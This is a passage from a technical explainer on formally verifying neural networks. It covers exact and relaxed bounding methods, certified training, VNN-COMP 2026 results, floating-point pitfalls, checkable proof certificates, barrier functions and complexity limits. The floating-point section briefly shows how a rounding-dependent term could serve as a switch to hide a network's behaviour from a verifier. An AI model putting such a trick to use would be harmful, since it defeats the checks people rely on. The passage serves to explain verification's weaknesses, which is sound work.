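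Older exact methods use a general-purpose solver. Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou look for a counterexample, in this case an input with y > 2.5. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes the procedure. The solver first treats h₁ and h₂ as free variables that satisfy only linear constraints, such as h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂. If no solution exists, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver may find a solution such as x = (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5. This isn't a real counterexample, since ReLU(1) is 1, so the solver picks a neuron and splits the problem into cases by the sign of its input.

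Mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, encodes the same choice. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ uδ,  h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and setting δ = 0 forces h = 0, so the encoding is exact. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the line bound of the linear relaxation. In the example, adding h ≤ 2δ and h ≤ z + 2(1 − δ) gives 2h ≤ z + 2. The complete method differs from the incomplete one in requiring δ to be a whole number.

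### How tight a relaxation can be

Methods that treat one neuron at a time cannot avoid splitting by using a better relaxation. A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. The smallest convex set that contains the ReLU graph is the triangle between the graph and the line joining its ends, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter than this triangle.

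The triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds even for very simple functions, such as the maximum of two numbers a and b, which a network can compute as b + ReLU(a − b). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives the upper bound (a + b + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5, although the maximum cannot exceed 1. Rewriting the network doesn't help, because the relaxation is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this maximum, according to an earlier theorem cited in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024).

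Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons jointly. In the example network, h₁ and h₂ can each reach 2 but their sum cannot exceed 2, and a relaxation that includes this joint constraint proves the claim without splitting into cases. Mao and colleagues proved that such relaxations would be incomplete even with unlimited resources.

Their counterexample is a network whose first part maps the inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂). The reachable pairs include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on every reachable pair. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0. A relaxation that passes a convex set from layer to layer therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it considers together. Other networks make the error arbitrarily large, and the result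 extends to relaxations that treat any fixed number of layers jointly.

Mao and colleagues also give two ways around the barrier. A verifier can split the input region into convex pieces, or it can rewrite the network with additional ReLU neurons that leave its function unchanged but make the joint relaxation exact. Single-neuron relaxations cannot in general be made exact by such rewriting, so joint relaxations have a fundamental advantage over them.

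Semidefinite relaxations reason about products of neurons. They start from the fact that h = ReLU(z) exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. For the example, the last condition gives h₁² = h₁(x₁ + x₂) and h₂² = h₂(x₁ − x₂). Adding these two equations and writing d for h₁ − h₂ gives, after rearrangement,

(y − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

Hence y ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.42, which proves the claim without any splitting. A semidefinite solver searches for such arguments automatically. It treats every product of two variables as a separate unknown, collects these unknowns in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which ensures that every square built from the variables is non-negative. However, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of neurons.

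*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies a tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation. It splits each neuron's input into a positive and a negative part and also requires the product of any two non-negative quantities to be non-negative. Using the same two neurons as the example above, the paper shows how this rules out combinations that the standard semidefinite relaxation allows. On random networks with two inputs, the tighter relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

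Solving the relaxation directly takes a lot of computation. In a timing test, the standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues replace the large matrix with the product of a thin two-column matrix and its own transpose, which reduces the number of unknowns to a small multiple of the number of neurons. On a network with ten hidden neurons, this matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. The faster search can stop at a local optimum, which doesn't give a valid bound. A second step has to confirm that the solution is globally optimal, and so far that step is as large a problem as the original one. It is unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact for larger, trained networks.

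### Training networks that are easy to verify

If bounds that are fast to compute are too loose for a network, developers can train a different network for which those bounds are tight. Certified training lowers the error on each example, as ordinary training does, but also lowers a worst-case error over all inputs within a distance ε of the example, calculated from interval bounds. These bounds are fast enough to compute at every training step, and training gradually moves the weights to values that keep the intervals narrow.

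A network that computes 2·ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum as the example network, and interval propagation finds that maximum exactly because x₁ appears only once. But the two networks compute different functions. At the input (0, 1), the example network outputs 1 and the simpler network outputs 0. If the outputs in the training data depended on x₂ near that input, the simpler network would get them wrong.

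On real data, the loss of accuracy is large. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six image classifiers trained with a current method that combines ordinary and worst-case error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained for ε = 2/255 (two steps on the usual 256-shade scale) labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the α,β-CROWN verifier also proved that no change within ε alters the correct label. With ε = 8/255, the two figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary classifiers, which have no such guarantee, label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

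Certified training doesn't make verification trivial either. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases unsettled. A wider version of the ε = 2/255 classifier had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) than the narrower one but lower certified accuracy (60.3%), and the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. Nobody can yet tell which network is more robust. The wider one may be, since the unsettled images could raise its certified accuracy to 74.6% and the narrower one's only to 72.6%.

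### What verifiers can handle

The ACAS Xu networks, 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have been a standard test since Reluplex. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs, one per manoeuvre. The properties to be verified cover large regions of the input space, such as all situations where the other aircraft is far away and much slower. In 2017, verification took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, many in about two seconds.

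The competition's main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds and the branch and bound described above, adds joint constraints on several neurons, and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answer from it.

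Nearly a third of the problems come from a single set of very small networks, safeNLP, and without it the winner's share falls to 91%. The results for individual sets are more informative than the total:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
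| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

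*Results of α,β-CROWN at VNN-COMP 2026, from Ladner and colleagues.*

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16, an image classifier, is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties but left 77 of 200 unresolved for transformers less than a thousandth of the size. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons can change sign within the input region and how well the verifier can bound the network's operations. The VGG-16 problems are local robustness properties, and some allow only one pixel to change. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets and left out problems that plain CROWN could easily prove, so the shares don't estimate how often verification would succeed in practice.

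Verifying global properties is feasible when a network has few inputs. The cersyve problems concern the entire range of states of a controlled system, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12. For language, verifying even a small network gives only a limited guarantee. The safeNLP classifiers take as input 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence. The proofs cover boxes of these numbers around known sentences and their paraphrases, but they don't guarantee that a new paraphrase will fall inside a box.

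SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much the splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples by following gradients, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound, and it ran without a graphics processor. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Basic tools can often refute a false claim about a network, but they were not enough for most of the proofs.

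Transformers are harder to verify because of their attention layers. An attention layer computes a score for each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (softmax), and uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. The scores are products of uncertain quantities, so the triangle for ReLU doesn't apply. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves part of this problem exactly by finding the smallest possible average when each score has a known interval and the values are fixed. This minimum occurs when the scores for the lowest values are at the top of their intervals and the rest are at the bottom, so after sorting the values, an algorithm needs to check only a short list of combinations. The method then combines this result with CROWN bounds for the rest of the network.

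The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers, and their designers shrank them and simplified one operation to make verification possible. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of these networks, while the winner proved 123. It is hard to tell whether the other 77 are correct, because the designers removed nearly all problems with a known counterexample, so a verifier that wrongly answered "holds" would seldom be caught. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets.

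Work on actual language models has covered only parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and in one layer of the larger GPT-2 medium. The bounds hold for small variations of the input around a given text, and they apply to where the attention goes, not to the model's final output. CROWN did better than plain intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2. Other work restricts the architecture. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers models that classify text, such as BERT, but not those that generate it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to language models and accepts incompleteness in order to scale.

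### Exact numbers and floating-point numbers

A deployed network rounds after every operation, so its output can depend on the order in which the program adds numbers. The usual 32-bit format represents only multiples of 8 near 100 million. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore gives 100 million, and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. If the program subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

This can invalidate a correct proof. Write M for 100 million and add one term to the example network:

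y = h₁ + h₂ + ReLU(1 − ((1 + M) − M)).

In exact arithmetic, the new term is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so the proof of y ≤ 2.5 still holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, with the operations in the order written, the term is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, and the input (1, 0) gives y = 3. Someone could use such a term as a switch to hide a behaviour from a verifier. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, so the violation can appear on one machine and not on another. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore argues that verifiers described as sound have the wrong target, because they bound the full-precision function rather than the program that people run.

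The verifier's arithmetic is a separate source of error. Most verifiers calculate their bounds in floating point for speed, and a bound that rounds the wrong way can make a false claim appear proved. A verifier can prevent this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT, the third-placed entry in 2026, is sound in floating point on an ordinary processor, but its developers do not claim this for its faster runs on graphics processors.

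Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier rounds of VNN-COMP accepted inputs that violated the stated constraints by a tiny amount, so one verifier could report a counterexample just outside the constraints while another correctly proved that the property held within them. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026 the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and a fixed reference program computes the output. If the output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise another verifier that answered "holds". They acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so answers very close to the limit still depend on that implementation.

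A proof can allow for ordinary rounding by leaving a margin. If rounding changes the output by at most r, then a proof of y ≤ 2.5 − r for the exact network establishes y ≤ 2.5 for the deployed one. The original example has a margin of 0.5, far more than the error 32-bit rounding could introduce in so small a calculation. A reliable r is hard to obtain for a large network because it depends on the size of every intermediate number. Such an analysis would reveal the problem in the altered network, where a sum near 100 million can be off by as much as 4. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in robustness certificates that rely on a bound on how fast a network's outputs can change.

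## Proofs that an independent checker can verify, and their size

A verifier that answers "holds" may be wrong because of rounding or ordinary programming errors. Verifiers are large programs, heavily optimised for speed, and Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that researchers had already found several errors in such tools. Anyone can check a counterexample, but an answer of "holds" normally comes without evidence.

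Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct. The alternative, as in proof-carrying code, is that the verifier records evidence while it searches and a small checker confirms that evidence afterwards.

### The certificate for a single case

The evidence rests on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities from 1902. Let Av ≤ b be a list of linear inequalities in the variables v. The list has no solution if and only if there are multipliers λ ≥ 0, one per inequality, with

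λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

In other words, if the inequalities contradict each other, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them so that every variable cancels and the result is "0 ≤ a negative number". The checker needs only the easy half of the lemma, which is that if such multipliers exist, there is no solution, because a solution would make the false sum true. The harder half guarantees that the prover can always find multipliers when there is no solution.

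The two-neuron network from the previous section has inputs between −1 and 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 2.5. When both ReLU inputs are non-negative, y = 2x₁. A counterexample in this case would need y ≥ 2.5, but the input range requires x₁ ≤ 1. The certificate for this case is just the multiplier 2. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, and adding this to −y ≤ −2.5 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5.

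This calculation starts from the simplified formula y = 2x₁. A verifier usually keeps each step of the network as a separate equation. With z₁ and z₂ for the inputs of the two ReLUs, the equations in this case are

x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0

x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0

z₁ − h₁ = 0

z₂ − h₂ = 0

h₁ + h₂ − y = 0.

Isac and colleagues use a version of the lemma that suits this form. The certificate has one multiplier per equation, and the checker determines which bounds to use. Here all five multipliers are 1, and the sum of the equations is 2x₁ − y = 0. The checker computes the largest value the left side can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. This value is 2·1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the left side cannot be 0.

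This version also tolerates small errors in the multipliers, because any combination of true equations is a true equation. If rounding changes the first multiplier to 1.001, a few variables no longer cancel exactly, and the largest possible value rises from −0.5 to −0.498. The certificate remains valid because this value is still negative. It would fail only if errors raised the value to zero or above.

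### From single cases to a tree

A certificate for the whole property follows the verifier's case tree. Each branching point names the neuron whose sign the verifier fixed, and each leaf holds the multipliers that rule out a counterexample in that case. For the example, the tree has three leaves:

- If z₁ and z₂ are both non-negative, the five multipliers above give the contradiction.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
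- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂, whatever the sign of z₂.

In the last leaf, the sign of z₂ is still undetermined, so no linear equation connects h₂ to z₂, and the verifier adds the lemma h₂ ≤ 2. The equations give z₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, a bound justified by a multiplier. The ReLU of a number that is at most 2 is also at most 2, so h₂ ≤ 2. This second step uses a rule about ReLU from a short list built into the checker.

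The checker walks through the tree from the top. At each branching point, it confirms that the neuron being split exists in the network and that the two branches cover both of its signs. Otherwise, a faulty prover could leave out the case that contains a counterexample. The checker also confirms that each lemma follows from a permitted rule and that each leaf's multipliers produce a contradiction. It never has to solve a linear program or decide which neuron to split.

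The certificate for one leaf is short, with at most one number per equation and about two equations per neuron. But k undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ leaves, which is about a million for k = 20 and a trillion for k = 40. The size of the full certificate therefore depends mostly on how well the verifier avoids splitting.

### Proofs from Marabou and a verified checker

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou. The solver tightens its bounds on variables many thousands of times, and storing a proof for every change would take too much memory. Instead, they store two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current upper bound and one for its current lower bound, which both refer directly to the original equations. If the solver derives z₁ ≤ 2 from the first equation and then h₁ ≤ 2 from the third, it adds the two equations, records h₁ = x₁ + x₂ as the reason for the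 bound on h₁, and no longer needs the intermediate step.

Marabou tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, for a total of 180 cases. It reported that the property held in 113 cases, and its proofs for these had 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proof. The checker accepted every leaf in 97 of the 113 proofs and rejected a total of 77 leaves in the other 16.

A slower solver with sound arithmetic then confirmed, in less than 20 seconds each, that none of the 77 rejected cases contained a counterexample, so Marabou's answers were right even though its proofs of them were wrong. Isac and colleagues suggest using the two programs together, with the fast verifier doing most of the verification and the precise solver repairing the few leaves that fail.

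Producing the proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than finding them. The 5.7% figure understates the slowdown from certification because the team switched off some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, and the proofs do not cover that step.

The checker could have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is open to the same kind of error as the verifier. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that if it accepts a tree, the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints it was given have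 no solution.

The proof follows the structure of the tree. For a leaf, it uses the easy half of Farkas' lemma. Proving that half took nearly 200 lines in Imandra, including the auxiliary results. For a branching point, it shows that every solution of the parent's constraints satisfies those of at least one branch, so if neither branch has a solution, the parent has none. The theorem covers only the constraints that the checker receives. Users still have to trust Imandra and the translation of the network into those constraints.

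Desmartin and colleagues ran the checker on 276 proofs about a collision predictor with 137 ReLU neurons and 180 proofs about a robot controller with 32. It accepted all of them, as did Marabou's own checker, but it was far slower:

| | Collision predictor | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof (Marabou) | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Checking it (Marabou's own checker) | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
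| Checking it (verified checker) | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

*Average times per property, from Desmartin and colleagues.*

The verified check took more than four times as long as the search. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to exact arithmetic and part to their use of simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. Better data structures could make the check faster. They tested only proofs that were smaller than 5 megabytes and had no ReLU lemmas, which the checker did not yet handle.

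### How large the certificates are

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* gives the most detailed measurements of certificate size. It notes that Marabou records every lemma it derives, including many that the final proof does not use. In the two-neuron example, the solver might record both h₁ ≤ 2 and h₂ ≤ 2 before it splits. Only h₂ ≤ 2 appears in a leaf, so h₁ ≤ 2 can be removed. The algorithm finds unneeded lemmas by working backwards from each leaf to the bounds it uses, then to the bounds from which those were derived, and so on.

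A further step uses the margin in each contradiction to remove unneeded lemmas. Suppose a leaf ends in 0 ≤ −0.5, and one of its lemmas contributes 0.3 to that margin. Without the lemma, the leaf would still end in 0 ≤ −0.2, so the proof doesn't need it. The algorithm keeps removing lemmas as long as the right-hand side stays negative, so a claim that holds by a wide margin tends to have a shorter proof than one that is only just true.

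| Networks | ReLU neurons | Parameters | Multiplier lists, before → after | Checking time, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 500 | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 s |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 128 | 4,000 | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 65–198 | 1,000–4,000 | 163,592 → 51,493 | 14 → 2.8 s |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 13,000 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66 → 8.2 s |
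| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 1,750 | 575,000 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 s |

*Average size and checking time of Marabou's proofs before and after minimisation, from Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification. Parameter counts are rounded and follow from the network architectures.*

For all but the digit classifier, even the minimised proof contains more lists of multipliers than the network has parameters. Each list for an ACAS Xu network can hold up to 605 numbers, one per equation, so the average certificate contains between 4 and 2,400 numbers per parameter, depending on how many multipliers are zero. The digit classifier's proof has only one list for every 50 parameters, but each list can hold about 3,500 numbers. Its properties are also much narrower, because each proof rules out only one wrong label for small changes to one image.

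These certificates are thus larger than the networks they describe, or at best comparable in size, but this doesn't show that certificates must be that large. Each proof records one particular search, and a different search might have needed far fewer cases. Even without changing the search path, the algorithm could discard more than 80% of the lists for ACAS Xu.

With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version of Marabou ran out on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu properties and settled the other 123. A version that removed unused lemmas during the search never ran out of memory. It settled 151 properties and reached the five-hour time limit on the other 29. For the digit classifier, an average proof took 21 minutes to find and 27 minutes to check, and minimisation cut the checking time to 6 minutes.

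None of this applies yet to the most successful verifiers. *Proof Minimization* reports only a handful of attempts to make neural network verifiers produce proofs, and it leaves linear relaxations, on which α,β-CROWN depends, to future work. In principle, the slopes and multipliers that α,β-CROWN optimises could serve as a certificate. A checker could use them to recompute each bound once, without searching for better values. It would have to round safely and pass through the whole network for every leaf.

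### Fewer numbers per leaf, or a smaller network

A certificate could also be smaller if each leaf needed fewer multipliers. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that a contradictory list of linear inequalities in d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however long the list is. With one variable, two inequalities are enough, such as x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ 1.25 in the example. With two variables, each inequality allows a half-plane, and if no point lies in all the half-planes, some set of at most three of them has no point in common.

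To find a sparse certificate, the prover solves another linear program to find the multipliers that give the strongest contradiction among all valid multipliers that add up to 1. These multipliers must satisfy d + 1 equations, one for each variable that must cancel and one for the total. A linear program with d + 1 equations always has an optimal solution at a corner, where at most d + 1 multipliers are non-zero.

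Here d is the number of variables in the system, normally including the hidden neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 610 variables if each ReLU's input and output count separately, so by the theorem each leaf needs at most 611 multipliers. If the signs of all neurons are fixed at a leaf, every neuron is a linear function of the five inputs, so the prover can eliminate the hidden variables and use at most six multipliers. The certificate then takes less storage but more work to check, because the checker has to reconstruct those linear functions by multiplying out the network's weights.

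Gokavarapu's certificates consist of exact fractions, and the variables must cancel completely. One of his examples proves that the sum of two neurons, ReLU(x₁ − ¾) and ReLU(x₂ − ¾), never exceeds ½ when the inputs are between 0 and 1. The line bound shows that each neuron is at most a quarter of its input, so the multipliers ¼, ¼, 1 and 1 prove the claim with no case split. The theorem limits how many fractions a leaf needs, but not how many digits they have, and it doesn't reduce the number of leaves.

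Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose proving the property for a smaller network instead of the original. The method removes neurons with similar bounds from a layer and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. The certificate consists of a proof that the smaller network has the property and a proof that its output intervals always contain the original network's output.

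In the two-neuron network, the method could remove h₂, which lies between 0 and 2, and leave y = h₁ + [0, 2]. This smaller network would be enough to prove y ≤ 4.5 using only one neuron. It is too coarse to prove y ≤ 2.5, because it allows outputs up to 4. The method would then have to put h₂ back and would save nothing. Elboher and colleagues describe the design but leave its implementation and evaluation to future work, so how much it saves on real networks is unknown.

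### Networks with two-valued neurons

In a binarized network, every weight and every neuron takes one of two values. Such a network runs efficiently on small devices. Each neuron switches on when enough of its inputs have the right value, so the whole network can be expressed as logical constraints and given to a solver. Such solvers have produced checkable proofs for years, and no rounding can occur because all the numbers are whole.

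Farkas' lemma alone is not enough for these proofs. For example, if six neurons, each with the value 0 or 1, are split into two groups of three, and no two neurons in the same group can be on together, then at most two neurons can be on, one per group. But if fractional values were allowed, setting all six neurons to ½ would satisfy every constraint and give a total of 3, so no combination of the linear inequalities can prove a limit below 3.

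The missing step is rounding. For a group with neurons a, b and c, adding a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1 gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, or a + b + c ≤ 1.5. Since the sum is a whole number, it is at most 1. Adding the limits for the two groups gives the correct total of 2. A checker that accepts rounding as a rule can confirm this in a few steps, whereas a proof by Farkas' lemma has to split into cases. The length of a proof therefore depends on both the network and the rules the checker accepts.

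### Sharing proofs between related properties

Users often need many proofs about one network. To show that no change to three pixels alters the label of a 28 by 28 pixel image, a verifier must cover 80 million possible sets of three. Even if it handles many sets at once, thousands of very similar problems remain, and their proofs may share parts.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies one way to reuse parts of a proof. The verifier first finds a set of intervals for the neurons in a middle layer, called a template, and proves that every combination of values within them leads to the right label. For each new problem, it computes bounds up to that layer. If the bounds at that layer lie within the template, the rest of the proof is already done.

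Suppose that a network has L layers, that the template applies after layer k, and that a share ρ of the problems fit into it. If each layer takes the same time, the speed-up is

1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where c is the cost of building and looking up templates as a fraction of the original running time. With nine layers and a template after the second, sharing could make verification at most 4.5 times as fast, even if every problem fitted and the templates cost nothing.

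Das and colleagues measured much smaller gains on sets of 750,000 problems per network. The largest speed-up was by a factor of 2.1, for a digit classifier trained to be easy to verify. For an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, no problem fitted into a template, and the usual method of sharing made verification about 10% slower. Their method, FastCert, first tries templates on 200 problems and doesn't use them if they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the usual method.

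The main obstacle to sharing is that different problems make different neurons unstable. If a neuron's input can change sign in one problem, it can also change sign in any template that contains that problem. As a template covers more varied problems, it gains unstable neurons, each of which loosens the bounds, until the verifier can no longer prove anything about it. Templates that cover fewer problems avoid this, but the verifier then needs more of them. Sharing can save a moderate constant factor when related problems make the same neurons unstable, but it saves little when they don't.

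### Lyapunov and barrier functions for learned controllers

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and chooses an action. Safety depends on what happens over an unlimited number of steps from infinitely many possible starting points. A verifier cannot follow all these trajectories, but for many systems a single function can certify that they are all safe.

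A barrier function B assigns a number to every state x and has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that can follow x.

A trajectory that starts at a permitted state has B ≤ 0 at the start and, by the third condition, at every later step, so it can never reach an unsafe state. The verifier needs to check only a single step, but it must do so for every state with B ≤ 0.

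Consider a vehicle x metres from the centre of its lane, with a very small neural network as its controller. Gusts of wind push the vehicle sideways by up to 0.4 metres per step, so its next position is

x′ = x − 1.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) + w, with −0.4 ≤ w ≤ 0.4.

The vehicle starts within 0.5 metres of the centre and must never be more than 1 metre away. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 meets the first two conditions. For the third, x′ = −x/2 + w if x ≥ 0, and x′ = x/2 + w if x < 0. In both cases, |x′| is at most |x|/2 + 0.4, which is at most 0.9 when |x| ≤ 1. B is therefore a valid barrier function, and it covers every sequence of gusts, however long.

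A controller can be safe even if a candidate is rejected. The function |x| − 0.5 also meets the first two conditions but not the third, because a gust can move the vehicle in one step from 0.5 metres to 0.65, beyond the function's limit. Yet from any permitted start the vehicle always stays within 0.8 metres.

A Lyapunov function V certifies that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. (Over infinitely many steps, V must also not level off above zero.) Without wind, V(x) = |x| works for the example, since the distance from the centre halves at each step and falls below a thousandth of its starting value after ten. With wind, V can increase near the centre, where a gust can outweigh the correction. V is certain to decrease only when the vehicle is more than 0.8 metres from the centre.

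Finding such a function by hand is difficult for more complicated systems, so researchers often train a small neural network to be one. They penalise the network at each sampled state where it breaks a condition. A verifier then checks all the other states for violations, and researchers can add any it finds to the sample and train again. The network becomes a certificate only once the verifier finds no violation.

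To check the step condition, the verifier has to analyse several functions together. It applies the controller to the state, the equations of motion to the result, and the trained function to both the old and the new state. The proof covers only a vehicle that moves as those equations describe. If real gusts reach 0.6 metres, the proof for the example remains correct but no longer covers the real vehicle.

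The cersyve problems in the table above are of this kind, and their states consist of two to six numbers. Six of the 12 trained candidates broke a condition, so training alone was not reliable. According to *Proof Minimization*, Marabou produced proofs for five of the other six and ran out of its 2 gigabytes of memory on the sixth.

Verification took 87 seconds on average, or 105 seconds with minimisation. The minimised proofs had about 51,000 lists of multipliers and took 2.8 seconds to check. The trained network fits in a few kilobytes, but anyone who receives it without the proof has to repeat the search to confirm that it is valid. With the proof, they can skip the search, but they have to store at least a dozen times as many numbers as the network has parameters.

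## Why some true properties may have no short proof

The size of Marabou's certificates depends on how the verifier searched, but some true properties may have no short proof, whatever the search method. Whether such properties exist for neural networks depends on an open problem in complexity theory that is closely related to P versus NP.

### NP and coNP

Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of a problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial size that a program can check in polynomial time, though finding the certificate may take far longer.

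Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post on P versus NP, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If such a group exists, a list of its members is a certificate, and a checker has to look up 44,850 pairs. If no such group exists, it is unclear what anyone could write down to prove it, other than a check of every possible group.

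coNP is the mirror image of NP: every "no" has a short certificate. The question "Is it true that no 300 users are all friends?" is of this kind, because a single group of 300 would refute it. Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other NP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP. Finding groups of friends is NP-complete when the group size can vary, and so is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem gives a logic formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

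### A logic formula as a network

An input that violates a property is a natural certificate that the property fails. But the search for such an input is in NP only if some violating input has a short description, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Katz and colleagues overlooked this in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, where they first argued that the search is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange supplied the missing step in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, and a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution with polynomially many digits.

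The other half of the proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a network, with 1 for true, 0 for false and 1 − a for "not a".

1. The clause "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
2. The statement that all m clauses hold becomes ReLU(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1)), where c₁ to cₘ are the values of the clauses. This is 1 if every clause is 1, and 0 if any clause is 0.
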